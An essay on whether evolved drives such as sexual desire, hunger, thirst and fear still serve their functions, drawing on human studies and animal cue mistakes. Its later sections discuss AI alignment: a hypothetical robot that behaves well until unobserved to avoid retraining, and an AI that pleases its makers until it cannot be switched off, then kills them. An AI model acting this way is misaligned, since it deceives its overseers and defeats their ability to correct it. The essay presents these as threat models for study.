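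Another possibility is that small, wealthy families survive disasters better, an advantage that four generations in peaceful Sweden could not reveal. According to Colleran, researchers who modelled this found it extremely difficult to identify conditions under which lineages that have few children late in life outlast those that have many early.

Concentrating on a few children may have made more sense in the past. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) found evidence in church records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland of a trade-off between the number of children a woman had and how well those children did. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia. In families that passed down their own land, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. Where the government had redistributed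 land, so that inheritance mattered less, having siblings made little difference. Even so, parents in societies like these usually responded by favouring one heir, and seldom by having fewer children.

The wish to give each child a good start therefore looks like a proxy for having more grandchildren. When land and food limited who could marry and raise a family, children who prospered tended to have more children of their own. In a country where almost everyone can afford to have children, more prosperity no longer brings more grandchildren, but parents want it for their children just as much.

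### What people still want

Sexual desire has survived, or few people would need contraception, and so has the wish for at least some children. The Swedish cohort had an average of 1.7 children overall and 2.3 among those who had any, which means that about 74 per cent became parents, even counting those who died young. By 2009, 78 per cent of their children had become parents too.

Pair bonds have weakened in some groups but not in others. Kaplan and Lancaster calculated how often men in Albuquerque stopped living with a child before the child was six. Among fathers who had not finished high school, the rate rose from about 5 per cent for children born before 1960 to 23 per cent for those born in the 1980s. Among fathers with graduate degrees, it stayed between 5 and 8 per cent. The men with the most education, who tended to have the smallest families, were also the most likely to stay and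 help raise their children.

Fertility treatment is the best evidence that people want children for their own sake. Couples going through IVF put up with injections, expense and repeated disappointment to reproduce without sex, which a desire for sex alone cannot explain. IVF takes planning, just as contraception does, and it is quite common for the same couple to use contraception for years and later turn to IVF.

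### Few men want to be sperm donors

Sperm donation separates having genetic offspring from almost everything else people want from family life. A donor can have ten or more children for a few hours of his time. Each carries as many of his genes as a child he raises himself, and he pays for none of their food or schooling. Very little else he could do in that time would pass on as many copies of his genes. If men wanted descendants as such, they would pay clinics to accept them as donors, but clinics instead advertise for donors and compensate them.

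Sperm donation is an imperfect test of how much men care about spreading their genes. Clinics turn down many applicants, some countries limit the number of families each donor can help, and there would never be enough demand for every man to have ten extra children this way. But these limits do not explain why so few men apply. Some may be embarrassed, or worry that a grown child will contact them one day. Those are good reasons, but a man who cared mainly about spreading his genes would hardly give up ten children to avoid embarrassment.

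When a couple uses donor sperm because the man is infertile, he raises a child who carries none of his genes, while the donor gets a genetic child he will probably never know. Couples pay a lot of money to be the ones raising the child. Many would have preferred a child related to both of them and turn to a donor only after other treatments have failed. Genetic relatedness therefore does matter to people, but having a child to love usually matters more when they can't have both. In the ancestral environment, men who formed lasting bonds and looked after their partners' children were mostly raising their own, so wanting this kind of family led to genetic offspring without anyone having that as a separate goal.

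### Selection has not stopped

All this describes people whose drives evolved before contraception. If children inherit some of what leads people to have large families today, the average wish for children should rise.

There is good evidence that selection still acts on humans. Goodman and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the number of children people have to measure selection in modern populations, because it predicted long-term fitness so well in Sweden. They cite studies finding that selection favours an earlier first birth in both sexes, and one finding that it favours lower cholesterol and blood pressure in American women.

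Researchers are less certain how strongly people inherit a tendency to have large families. Twin studies find that identical twins resemble each other in family size more than fraternal twins do, which suggests some genetic influence. In the Swedish cohort, however, people who grew up in homes with seven or more children had only about 0.05 standard deviations more children than those from the smallest families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any resemblance between parents and children may also come from upbringing, and Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data to separate this from genetic influence.

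An invented population gives a sense of the speed. Of 100 people, 25 have no children, 25 have one, 30 have two, 15 have three and 5 have four. That makes 150 children, or 1.5 per person. But large families supply more than their share of the next generation, so the average child has a parent with 2.4 children:

(25 × 1² + 30 × 2² + 15 × 3² + 5 × 4²) / 150 = 360/150 = 2.4

Heritability here is the fraction of the 0.9 difference between 2.4 and 1.5 that passes to the children genetically. If it is a tenth, average fertility rises by 0.09 in a generation, and at that pace it would take about seven generations, or two centuries, to get from 1.5 to the replacement level of 2.1. If it is a fifth, the recovery takes about a century.

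Culture can easily change faster than this. The world's fertility rate has fallen by about one child per woman since 1990, little more than a generation. That is over ten times the increase that the first of these calculations gives for the same period. Colleran describes models in which new ways of life that compete with raising children appear faster than selection can respond to the old ones. A gene that made people want children in 1950 might not have the same effect on people with different careers, housing and entertainment.

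Contraception has also changed what selection acts on. When sex reliably led to births, a person with a strong sex drive and no interest in children could still leave many descendants. Now that person may leave none, so selection favors an active wish for children more strongly than before. Medicine, however, has weakened selection for physical fertility. *Current global status of male reproductive health* points out that assisted conception may help to keep genes for low fertility in the population. Couples who badly want a child but have trouble conceiving can now pass on both their desire for children and their low fertility.

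The pill has been available for only two or three generations, and the wider decline in European birth rates began about five generations ago. It is too early to call low fertility a lasting failure of selection. It is also too early to call it the first stage of an adjustment, because modern conditions may change before selection can adapt people to them. Even if birth rates recover, sexual desire might not lead to births as reliably as it once did, since the recovery could come entirely from people with a stronger desire for children.

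## Food, family, fear and status

After contraception, overeating is probably the most common example in the argument from human evolution. It is easier to study than family size because researchers can put volunteers in a hospital ward, change the menu and weigh the leftovers. The results are more informative when overeating is compared with drives that have fared better, such as thirst and the love of one's children. Every drive has a function and responds to some cue. Hunger's function is to get the body enough energy, and an empty stomach is one of its cues.

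### Two weeks on each menu

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults in a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. The volunteers ate mostly ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, with half starting on each menu. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products, such as breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, that combine extracted ingredients with additives. The two menus contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. The kitchen served about twice as much as each person needed, and people ate as much or as little as they liked.

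Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed menu than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed menu and lost 0.9 kg on the other. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

Participants ate more of the ultra-processed meals before stopping, apparently without enjoying them more. They rated the two menus about equally pleasant and reported much the same hunger and fullness on both. If our taste for sugar and fat explains why we overeat foods like cookies, as the usual evolutionary account holds, one would expect them to have liked the ultra-processed meals more. With only 20 participants, however, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in liking.

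Each menu lasted only two weeks. Intake on the ultra-processed menu fell by about 25 kcal a day, and Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, calculate that the difference between the menus would have almost disappeared within another two weeks. This treats intake on the unprocessed menu as flat, but it was also falling, by about 8 kcal a day. Allowing for that, the difference would take about three weeks instead of two to reach zero if it kept shrinking at a constant rate, and there is no particular reason to expect that it would. In the second week of each menu, the difference was still 459 kcal a day.

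### Why people ate more

Part of the explanation seems to be that ultra-processed food has more calories per mouthful. Hall and colleagues matched the fibre in the two menus by dissolving supplements in the drinks, which also evened out the calories per gram. But without drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06. Someone who stops after 400 grams of food gets about 780 kcal from the ultra-processed meals and 420 from the unprocessed ones.

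Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results from a trial designed to separate the possible causes. Eighteen people, half the planned number, each spent a week on each of four diets. They ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on dense ultra-processed food with many "hyper-palatable" items than on minimally processed food. The other three reported differences add up to about 1,000 kcal, so they appear to be successive steps. On that reading, removing many of the hyper-palatable items cut intake by about 200 kcal a day, and also lowering the calories per gram cut it by another 630. Intake on ultra-processed food was then only about 170 kcal a day higher than on minimally processed food, a difference that could be due to chance.

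Texture also affects how much people eat. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) fed 41 Dutch adults only ultra-processed meals for two separate fortnights, one with textures that slow eating and one with textures that speed it up. The two diets had the same calories per gram, and people liked them equally. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, though it also contained less fat. The difference did not shrink over the 14 days, which counts against the idea that such effects soon wear off. In Hall's interim results, the diets did not differ significantly in eating speed, so speed is unlikely to explain the 1,000 kcal gap.

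Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, asked why Hall's volunteers took in less energy on the unprocessed menu. Leaving out drinks and snacks, all 20 ate a greater weight of unprocessed food, 57 per cent more on average, yet they took in 330 kcal a day less from it. Over half of that weight was in foods with less than 1 kcal per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues think people were partly seeking vitamins and minerals. If so, an old form of "nutritional intelligence" still works when the food is unprocessed. Another possible explanation is that the volunteers simply liked some of these foods, such as the blueberries, of which they ate 99 per cent.

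The same paper scores foods by how evenly their energy is divided between carbohydrate and fat:

blend = 1 − |2*x* − 1|

Here *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat. Sugar and oil score 0, and a food with equal energy from carbohydrate and fat scores 1. People find even blends, such as croissants, more rewarding than cheese or pretzels with the same calories. The ultra-processed foods people ate at lunch averaged 0.65, and the unprocessed foods averaged 0.43.

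Ultra-processed food does not always make people gain weight. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered each kind of diet to 55 adults in England for eight weeks. Both diets followed government advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food. Their usual diet was two thirds ultra-processed and mostly fell short of the government's advice, so either diet was probably an improvement. Ten people dropped out while eating the minimally processed food, which got lower ratings for flavour, and nobody dropped out while eating the ultra-processed food.

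Researchers disagree about what this evidence shows about processing itself. According to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, the trials converge on higher intake and weight. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, objects that the diets always differ in other ways. For example, nine Japanese men ate 813.5 kcal a day more during a week of ultra-processed food, but that food also had much less fibre. University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026) describes an article in *Science* in which Forde and others blame soft texture, high calorie density and poor nutrition, which a food can have however it is made. However, Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin considerably more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical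 nutrients.

For the argument from evolution, it hardly matters which of them is right. Hunger still gets people to eat, but the signal to stop has weakened. That signal seems to depend on bulk and chewing, which used to be a fair guide to calories. But this cannot fully explain obesity. Rutigliani and colleagues point out that obesity in the United States rose from about 12 per cent to almost 35 per cent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet barely changed.

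### Sweetness without sugar

Sweetness in fruit and honey was a cue for energy, but artificial sweeteners separate the two almost completely. Aspartame is roughly 200 times as sweet as sugar, so a can of diet cola needs only a trace of it and supplies almost no energy.

The body does not fully make up for the calories missing from sweetened diet drinks. In a 2012 Dutch trial, de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children a daily drink for 18 months, containing either sugar (104 kcal) or sweetener, without telling them which. The children given sugar gained 7.37 kg, and those given sweetener gained 6.35 kg. A 2022 World Health Organization review found that sweeteners reduced adults' weight by about 0.7 kg in mostly short trials. In studies that simply followed people over the years, those who used sweeteners were more likely to become obese, perhaps because people who are gaining weight switch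 to diet drinks.

When Tan and colleagues (2020) offered mice sugar water and artificially sweetened water, the mice drank both at first, but within two days they were drinking almost only the sugar water. Sensors in the gut detect sugar and send the brain a signal, separate from taste, that artificial sweeteners do not trigger. People may have something similar, but many still buy diet drinks for years. They often do so because the drinks contain no energy, so a drive can fail at its original function and still suit the person very well.

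### Drugs that reduce appetite

Some people take semaglutide or a similar drug to reduce their hunger, rather than trying to resist it as dieters do. These drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They suppress appetite and slow the emptying of the stomach. In a trial of 1,961 adults published in 2021, people on semaglutide lost on average 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent for people on a placebo.

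Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of American adults currently use GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, up from 3 per cent in 2024, and that 15 per cent have ever done so. KFF, a health research organisation, found that 12 per cent were using the drugs in late 2025, including people who took them for diabetes and other conditions. In YouGov's *Weight Loss Drugs* (2026), 28 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat interested in taking semaglutide to lose weight, and 48 per cent were not interested at all.

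Obesity among American adults peaked at 39.9 per cent in 2022, according to Gallup. Merritt (2025) reports that it had fallen to 37 per cent by 2025. The timing fits the spread of the drugs but does not prove they caused the fall.

Someone who asks a doctor for semaglutide has compared two futures and decided that their appetite is keeping them from the better one. The motive may be health, looks or playing with a grandchild. But the change lasts only as long as the treatment. Some people in the 2021 trial stopped taking the drug and regained about two thirds of the lost weight within a year.

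### Children, thirst and pain

Love of one's own children still works as well as any evolved drive in modern environments. In most past societies nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and now fewer than one in 25 die before the age of five. Vaccines and clean water caused most of this fall, while parents' love stayed the same. That love now leads parents to queue for vaccines, buy car seats and sit up all night in hospitals, none of which their ancestors could have done. The cue that tells parents which children are theirs is also still reliable, because a baby that a woman has given birth to, or that a couple has looked after from its first day, is nearly always their own.

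Puppies have some of the features that make babies appealing, including round faces and big eyes, and many owners call their dogs their children. But few parents neglect a child for a dog, so responding to this false cue mostly just costs them money.

Thirst works better still, because the body measures the concentration of the blood, which is very nearly what matters. People want to drink when their blood becomes only 1 or 2 per cent more concentrated, and nothing without water in it will satisfy them for long. Planning can even do worse than thirst. Almond and colleagues tested 488 runners after the 2002 Boston Marathon and found that 13 per cent had dangerously diluted blood, mainly because they had drunk too much during the race. Runners at the time often heard advice to drink before they felt thirsty.

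Pain usually marks damage to the body and comes at once. People who are born unable to feel it bite their tongues and walk on broken bones, and many die young. But a drug can take away pain without healing anything, and opioids also produce pleasure and then a craving. In 2023, nearly 80,000 Americans died of overdoses involving opioids, including some who had first been prescribed them for an injury.

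### Growing up together

People usually feel little desire for those they grew up with. The evidence that this aversion extends to unrelated children raised together on kibbutzim comes mainly from the sociologist Joseph Shepher. In 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim, he found only 14 between members of the same childhood group. None of those couples had spent all of their first six years together.

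These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the groups were small and young people met many others in the army, so chance alone would have produced few such marriages. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 people who had grown up this way, and many remembered being attracted to someone in their group.

Taiwan provides a better test, because parents there chose the couples. In a "minor" marriage, a family adopted a small girl, brought her up alongside their son and later married the two. In a "major" marriage, the bride and groom typically met as adults. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf reported in 1970 that 24.2 per cent of 132 minor marriages had ended in divorce or separation, compared with 1.2 per cent of 171 major ones. Minor marriages also produced roughly 30 per cent fewer children.

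Poverty or harsh treatment of adopted girls probably doesn't explain this, because Wolf found that adopted girls who later married a man from another household had about as many children as other wives. Fertility was lowest among women who had joined their future husband's family before they were three, as one would expect if the aversion depends on living together in early childhood.

The cue is still reliable in ordinary families, where the children who share a home are mostly siblings. But it can be missing when siblings are raised apart. Two children of the same sperm donor may grow up in different towns and meet at university, with no shared childhood to put them off each other.

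### Snakes and cars

Snakes kill roughly 100,000 people a year worldwide, and road accidents kill about 1.2 million. In the United States, snakes kill about five people a year and road accidents about 40,000. Yet many Americans who shudder at a picture of a snake drive to work without fear.

Primates learn some of their fear of snakes, but they learn it easily. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory monkeys with no fear of snakes a video of a terrified monkey, edited so that it seemed to be reacting to either a toy snake or flowers. The monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower version did not become afraid of flowers.

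People do fear a car when they are on foot and it is coming straight at them, because it is large, loud and getting closer, like a charging animal. A passenger travelling at 110 kilometres an hour has none of these cues. Experience does not help much either, because a reckless driver who gets home unharmed has had no warning. In this respect a fast road is like the snake-infested swamp that Samuelson and Swinkels described. People have to make up for the missing fear with seat belts and speed limits.

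### Status

In the past, higher status usually led to more children. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined studies of 33 non-industrial societies and found that men of higher status had more offspring, though the average correlation was only about 0.19. The link is less reliable in modern countries.

Status still brings money, allies and attention, so the drive for status has kept part of its function. But there are now many artificial ways to pursue it. Someone can spend a year climbing the rankings of an online game among strangers who will never lend them money or introduce them to a future spouse. Some gamers do make friends and even a living that way, so an observer can't always tell which kinds of status bring practical benefits.

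### Four explanations and nine drives

Four explanations might account for why some drives kept their function and others lost some of it. A drive may keep working as long as its cue still tracks its function. Drives may fail when technology can supply the cue without serving the function. They may last when harm comes quickly enough for people to correct themselves. Or the drives that last may be those that help with almost any other goal.

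| Drive | Still serves its function? | Cue still tracks the function? | Can technology supply the cue alone? | Quick harm when it goes wrong? | Useful for most other goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Taste for sweetness | Poorly | Poorly | Yes | No | No |
| Sexual desire | Poorly, for having children | Poorly | Yes | No | No |
| Love of one's children | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Sometimes | No |
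| Thirst | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding pain | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aversion to childhood companions | Yes, in most families | Yes, in most families | No | No | No |
| Fear of deadly things | Snakes yes, cars poorly | Snakes yes, cars poorly | Seldom | No | Yes |
| Seeking status | Partly | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

A drive's usefulness for other goals is a poor guide to whether it still serves its evolved function. This explanation fits four drives and fails for four, with hunger unclear. It fits thirst and pain, which are useful and still work, and sweetness and sexual desire, which are not especially useful and have lost much of their function. It fails for parental love, since parents love their children even though raising them is expensive and exhausting, and for the sexual aversion to childhood companions, which persists without helping with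 any other goal. It also fails for fear, because people feel safe in cars even though staying alive helps with every other goal. Usefulness may explain why people still want status, but they can go on wanting it long after it has stopped leading to children.

Quick harm is a better explanation, and six drives fit it. It accounts for thirst and pain, and for overeating, which does its damage slowly. It doesn't explain the sexual aversion to childhood companions, which works in most families although hardly anyone has learned it from the consequences of incest. Love of one's children and the desire for status are hard to classify.

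The explanation that technology supplies the cue alone fits seven of the nine cases. People pay for sweetness, sex and applause, so sellers profit by providing them as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest version often leaves out what the cue used to accompany. Nobody can do this with thirst, because its cue is in the blood. The two exceptions are pain, which people still mostly heed despite opioids, and fear. Cars are a new danger that lacks the old signs of danger by accident, not because anyone designed them to satisfy people's instincts.

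The explanation that a cue still tracks its function fits all nine cases, but it comes close to restating that the drive still works. It has content only when someone can identify the cue independently and predict where it will mislead. Living together in early childhood passes that test, because it led to the right prediction about Taiwanese couples. Researchers still disagree about which cues matter for hunger.

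The score also depends on who picked the drives. People who argue from human evolution choose striking failures, such as contraception and sugar, while their critics choose parental love because it is a striking success. Nobody drew these nine drives at random, so four successes out of nine is not an estimate of how human drives in general have fared. Adding sleep, keeping warm and disgust at rotten meat would raise the score. So would adding the urge to breathe, which never comes up because it serves nearly everyone perfectly. But that urge responds mainly to carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and hardly at all to a lack of oxygen. A worker who steps into a tank full of nitrogen still breathes out carbon dioxide as usual, so he feels nothing wrong and can pass out within a few breaths.

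## How planning changes the effect of evolved drives

A worker who knows that his urge to breathe won't make him leave a tank full of nitrogen can survive by clipping an oxygen meter to his jacket and leaving when it beeps. Here planning makes up for a drive's mistake, whereas with contraception it seems to cause one. The human record is evidence about planning only if we compare it with that of animals that plan much less, or not at all.

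### Bottles, roads and street lamps

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that the males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females, which have shiny brown wing cases. The bottles were also shiny and brown, and small bumps around the base reflected light much as the wing cases do.

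Gwynne and Rentz then laid four bottles on open ground. According to their 1983 paper, which KUNC (2013) quotes, two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed them. Another male clung to his bottle while ants bit his genitals. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, calls the drive "supernormal". Biologists use this word for responses to an exaggerated version of a natural cue, which an animal may prefer to the real thing.

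Mayflies make a similar mistake about water. Females lay their eggs on streams and lakes. A calm water surface reflects horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mainly from side to side, and mayflies use this light to find water. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that dry asphalt reflects such light too. When they laid out sheets of different materials near a Hungarian stream, mayflies swarmed over shiny black plastic, which polarizes light strongly, but showed little interest in shiny white plastic. A road can polarize light more strongly than the stream beside it, so mayflies may even prefer the road, where their eggs dry out and die.

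Sea turtles usually hatch at night and must reach the water quickly. They crawl towards the brightest low part of the horizon and away from tall dark shapes. On a natural beach this takes them to the sea, because the water reflects the night sky and the dunes inland are dark. If there is a street lamp inland, many crawl towards it and die of exhaustion or are run over by cars. In 1991, Blair Witherington and Karen Bjorndal published choice tests in which loggerhead hatchlings headed for violet and blue light but tended to avoid yellow. Some coastal towns now use amber lamps for this reason.

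The animals cannot fix these problems, but people can, by changing the lamps or the bottles. By 2016, the beer bottles on sale in Western Australia were mostly darker and no longer had bumps, and there was a rumour that the brewery had changed them for the beetles' sake.

A creature that plans may be harder to correct. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical robot whose makers train it to put strawberries in a metal bucket. The robot learns to throw them at the brightest thing around, which in training is the gleaming bucket. If it has only reflexes, it will throw strawberries at a street lamp during a test at night, and its makers can retrain it. A robot that plans might realize that its makers would retrain it, and throw strawberries into the bucket until nobody was watching.

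Animals that learn can correct some mistakes without planning. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, eat frogs, and many died after biting cane toads, a poisonous species introduced to Australia in 1935. Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine (2010) fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a drug that causes nausea. After release, these quolls survived longer than untrained ones. A quoll can learn this way only if the toad doesn't kill it, but a person can avoid toads after hearing what happened to someone else.

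### Large brains in new places

If flexible behaviour helps drives to keep their functions, animals with more of it should do better when people move them somewhere new. Daniel Sol, Richard Duncan and colleagues (2005) tested this on more than 600 introductions of birds outside their native ranges. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to invent more ways of feeding, which seemed to explain at least part of their advantage. Sol, Bacher and colleagues found a similar link in mammals in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (2008).

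A species that establishes itself has to find food, mates and places to raise its young, so several of its drives must still lead to offspring. This makes the bird study better evidence about drives than a test of intelligence alone would be. But relative brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and an even rougher one of planning. A large-brained bird might do well because it learns faster by trial and error, not because it plans.

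Two narrower comparisons found no advantage for larger brains. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success in Establishing Thriving Naturalized Populations* (2023) examined which of the parrot species seen in the continental United States had become established breeders. Only the time since people first introduced the species predicted success (*p* = 0.002); relative brain size (*p* = 0.341) and body mass did not. The analysis left out the number of birds released and the local temperature, either of which could matter. *How to behave when marooned*, a 2022 review, lists a comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size did not predict which had colonized islands. Parrots and crows all have large brains for birds, so these comparisons may have had too little variation in brain size to reveal an effect that appears across birds.

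It is also hard to tell whether large brains or difficult environments came first. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) compared over 1,200 species and found larger brains in those whose surroundings varied more. Their reconstructions are consistent with birds evolving larger brains after they moved into more seasonal regions, but the researchers also considered whether the birds already had large brains when they arrived.

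Animals can also cope without a large brain. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse live all year in cold, changeable places without especially large brains. Many grouse get through the winter on conifer needles and buds, which are poor food but easy to find. Brains also use a lot of energy, so a beetle with a bigger brain might avoid bottles but starve. *Smart Moves*, which looks at introduced reptiles and amphibians, explains that we should therefore expect each species to have a brain that balances the benefits of intelligence against the energy it uses.

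Humans have settled more widely than any of these birds. People were living in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic long before farming began. *The Selfish Machine* attributes human dominance to intelligence rather than strength or speed, and puts people and their livestock at more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals.

But much of that success depends on culture. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that people survive in harsh places by using techniques that built up over generations, and that no individual could have invented them all. For example, in 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior and lived largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. Wills wrote that it satisfied his appetite, but he kept getting weaker, and both men died. They had probably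 skipped preparation steps that protect people from an enzyme in the plant that destroys vitamin B1.

Their full stomachs misled them much as the bottles misled the beetles. Unlike the beetles, they noticed that something was wrong, but they did not know how to fix it. A Yandruwandha cook could avoid the problem by following the usual recipe, without knowing about vitamins. Some of what looks like individual planning in humans is copying, and any planning behind it may have happened generations earlier.

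### Repair and separation

Planning can help a drive serve its function again when a person notices that a cue no longer leads to what it used to and finds another way to get it. But planning can also separate the drive from its function, when a person finds an easier way to satisfy the drive without serving that function.

The oxygen meter is a repair, and so is IVF, which lets people have a child when sex has not led to one. A repair requires both knowledge and a desire for what the drive used to bring about. The worker using the meter wants to stay alive, and the couple using IVF want a child.

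People may know what function a drive evolved to serve and still have no wish to serve it. In the strawberry essay, the writer wants children because he likes them, and has no interest in donating to hundreds of sperm banks. He would therefore use his intelligence to fix a problem that kept him from having children, but not one that only kept his genes from spreading as widely as they could.

Contraception is the clearest case in which planning separates an evolved drive from reproduction. To invent it, people had to connect sex with a birth nine months later, find a step between them that they could block, and want sex without the birth. A beetle that mates with a bottle has also separated sex from reproduction, but only by accident. Unlike a couple using a condom, who know what they are doing, the beetle presumably cannot tell the bottle from a female, and a beetle that could would leave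 more offspring.

Better knowledge therefore has the opposite effect on the couple, because each advance in understanding has further separated sex from pregnancy. In the United States, about 85 in 100 women who have sex without contraception become pregnant within a year. The figure is about 20 for withdrawal, 7 for the pill and well under 1 for a contraceptive implant.

The pill works through a misleading cue. Its synthetic hormones imitate natural ones that are high during pregnancy, so the brain stops sending the signals that would release an egg. The woman's body is misled much as the beetle is, except that she has arranged it herself. Doctors use the same understanding of hormones in IVF to make the ovaries produce more eggs than usual.

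More planning can make an animal more or less likely to satisfy a drive in a way that serves the drive's function. Suppose there are ten ways to satisfy a drive. Nine serve its function, and the tenth does not but takes the least effort. One animal takes the first option it meets. A planner thinks of several options at random and picks the easiest, so it picks the tenth whenever that option comes to mind. A second planner does the same but also wants the function served, so it picks the tenth only if it thinks of no other option.

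| Options considered | Chance of missing the function if the planner wants only to satisfy the drive | Chance if the planner also wants the function served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The middle column rises because a planner who considers more options is more likely to think of the tenth option. The last column falls to zero as soon as the planner considers two options, because any two include at least one of the nine. Both planners search equally well and differ only in how they rank what they find.

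In practice, people may care about the function a drive evolved to serve but not enough to give up much for it, or they may wrongly think an easy option serves it. Where easy options that failed to serve the function existed in the past, selection would have favoured people who disliked them. The danger therefore comes mainly from options that are new or were previously out of reach, which planners are good at finding.

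### From blinking to curiosity

Planning influences some drives more than others. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) argues that people mostly still pursue the things selection favoured. A reply, apparently by the AI researcher Leo Gao, accepts that our drives are largely the same as our ancestors' but argues that the same drive can produce completely different behaviour depending on how much it leaves to reasoning.

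Gao's range has breathing and blinking at one end. It is hard to say whether a person has a goal of blinking or just blinks, much as a cup holds water without having any further goal of holding it. Curiosity, altruism, the desire for justice and the fear of death are at the other end, and they specify almost nothing about what to do. Selection could reinforce curiosity when it led people to try unfamiliar plants, but there was no opportunity for selection to reinforce building rockets or doing abstract mathematics. People worked out that these would satisfy the same drive.

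Hunger is somewhere in between. In the strawberry essay, the author's hunger leads him to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. He didn't evolve a drive to open fridges, but the result is still a meal. The essay contrasts this with an insect that tries to mate with anything with a red dot on it, including the Japanese flag.

Gao's main example is smallpox. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease, and many people regarded illness as a punishment from the gods. Then, within a few generations, people learned to make vaccines in bulk and set up international organizations to distribute them, and by 1980 smallpox was gone. People had always been curious, altruistic and afraid of death, and new knowledge changed what those drives led them to do. An observer who saw only the behaviour might wrongly conclude that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

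Gao thinks this is all that the argument about AI needs. Suppose an AI system wants to make tiny metal squiggles, and its makers can switch it off if they are unhappy with it. The system will keep them happy, but if it later reaches a position where they cannot switch it off, it may kill them and make squiggles. Its behaviour would have reversed, but its drive would be the same. On this view, the danger comes from abstract drives and a change in what is possible, so it does not matter whether selection ever had a single target. Gao thought in 2023 that the AI models of the time lacked drives this abstract, quite possibly for reasons related to why they were not more capable.

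Sotala replies that people can behave very differently from their ancestors without breaking with their values. If people long ago heard a story about sorcerers who destroyed a terrible disease forever, they might wonder why the sorcerers bothered to help other tribes, but they would understand the motive. They would also understand two tribes racing to reach the moon first. We can follow the characters in Homer and *Gilgamesh* for the same reason. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office workers, but Sotala thinks he would see the point of our way of life if he found that it could still bring him love, respect and power. (Whether he would then have changed his goals, or only his way of reaching them, is a separate question.) Sotala concludes that we would generally be pleased with the result if an AI's drives carried over like this.

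Sotala is probably right that our ancestors would recognize most of what we do, but this does not tell us whether our drives still serve their functions. The fight against smallpox would have looked very strange to a forager, but it served the function of the fear of death, survival, better than anything a forager could do. Contraception would be easier to explain, because a mother already carrying one child and feeding another would understand why someone might want sex without a third. But contraception separates the sex drive from reproduction, the function selection favoured it for.

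Recognition also depends on who is judging. Our ancestors would understand us because they had the same drives. The makers of the squiggle system do not share its interest in squiggles, and they might not have known about it while the system was keeping them happy. Sotala's conclusion holds if training gives an AI drives that we would approve of once we saw where they led. Gao worries that we may not be able to tell from good behaviour in training whether the AI has such drives.

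### Other differences between people and beetles

People and jewel beetles differ in far more than planning. People live for decades, so they have time to notice that something has stopped working. They also have hands, language and relatives who help them. A mayfly that could plan well would still have only a few days to do it. A turtle hatchling crawls to the sea only once, and if it goes the wrong way, it has no parent to carry it back. When people do better than these animals, planning may be only part of the reason.

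The animals are also a biased sample. The beetles became famous because their mistake was so striking, and successful mating gets little attention. Many animals with little ability to plan thrive in cities. Cockroaches and houseflies have simple drives but still produce huge numbers of offspring, because kitchens and rubbish happen to suit them.

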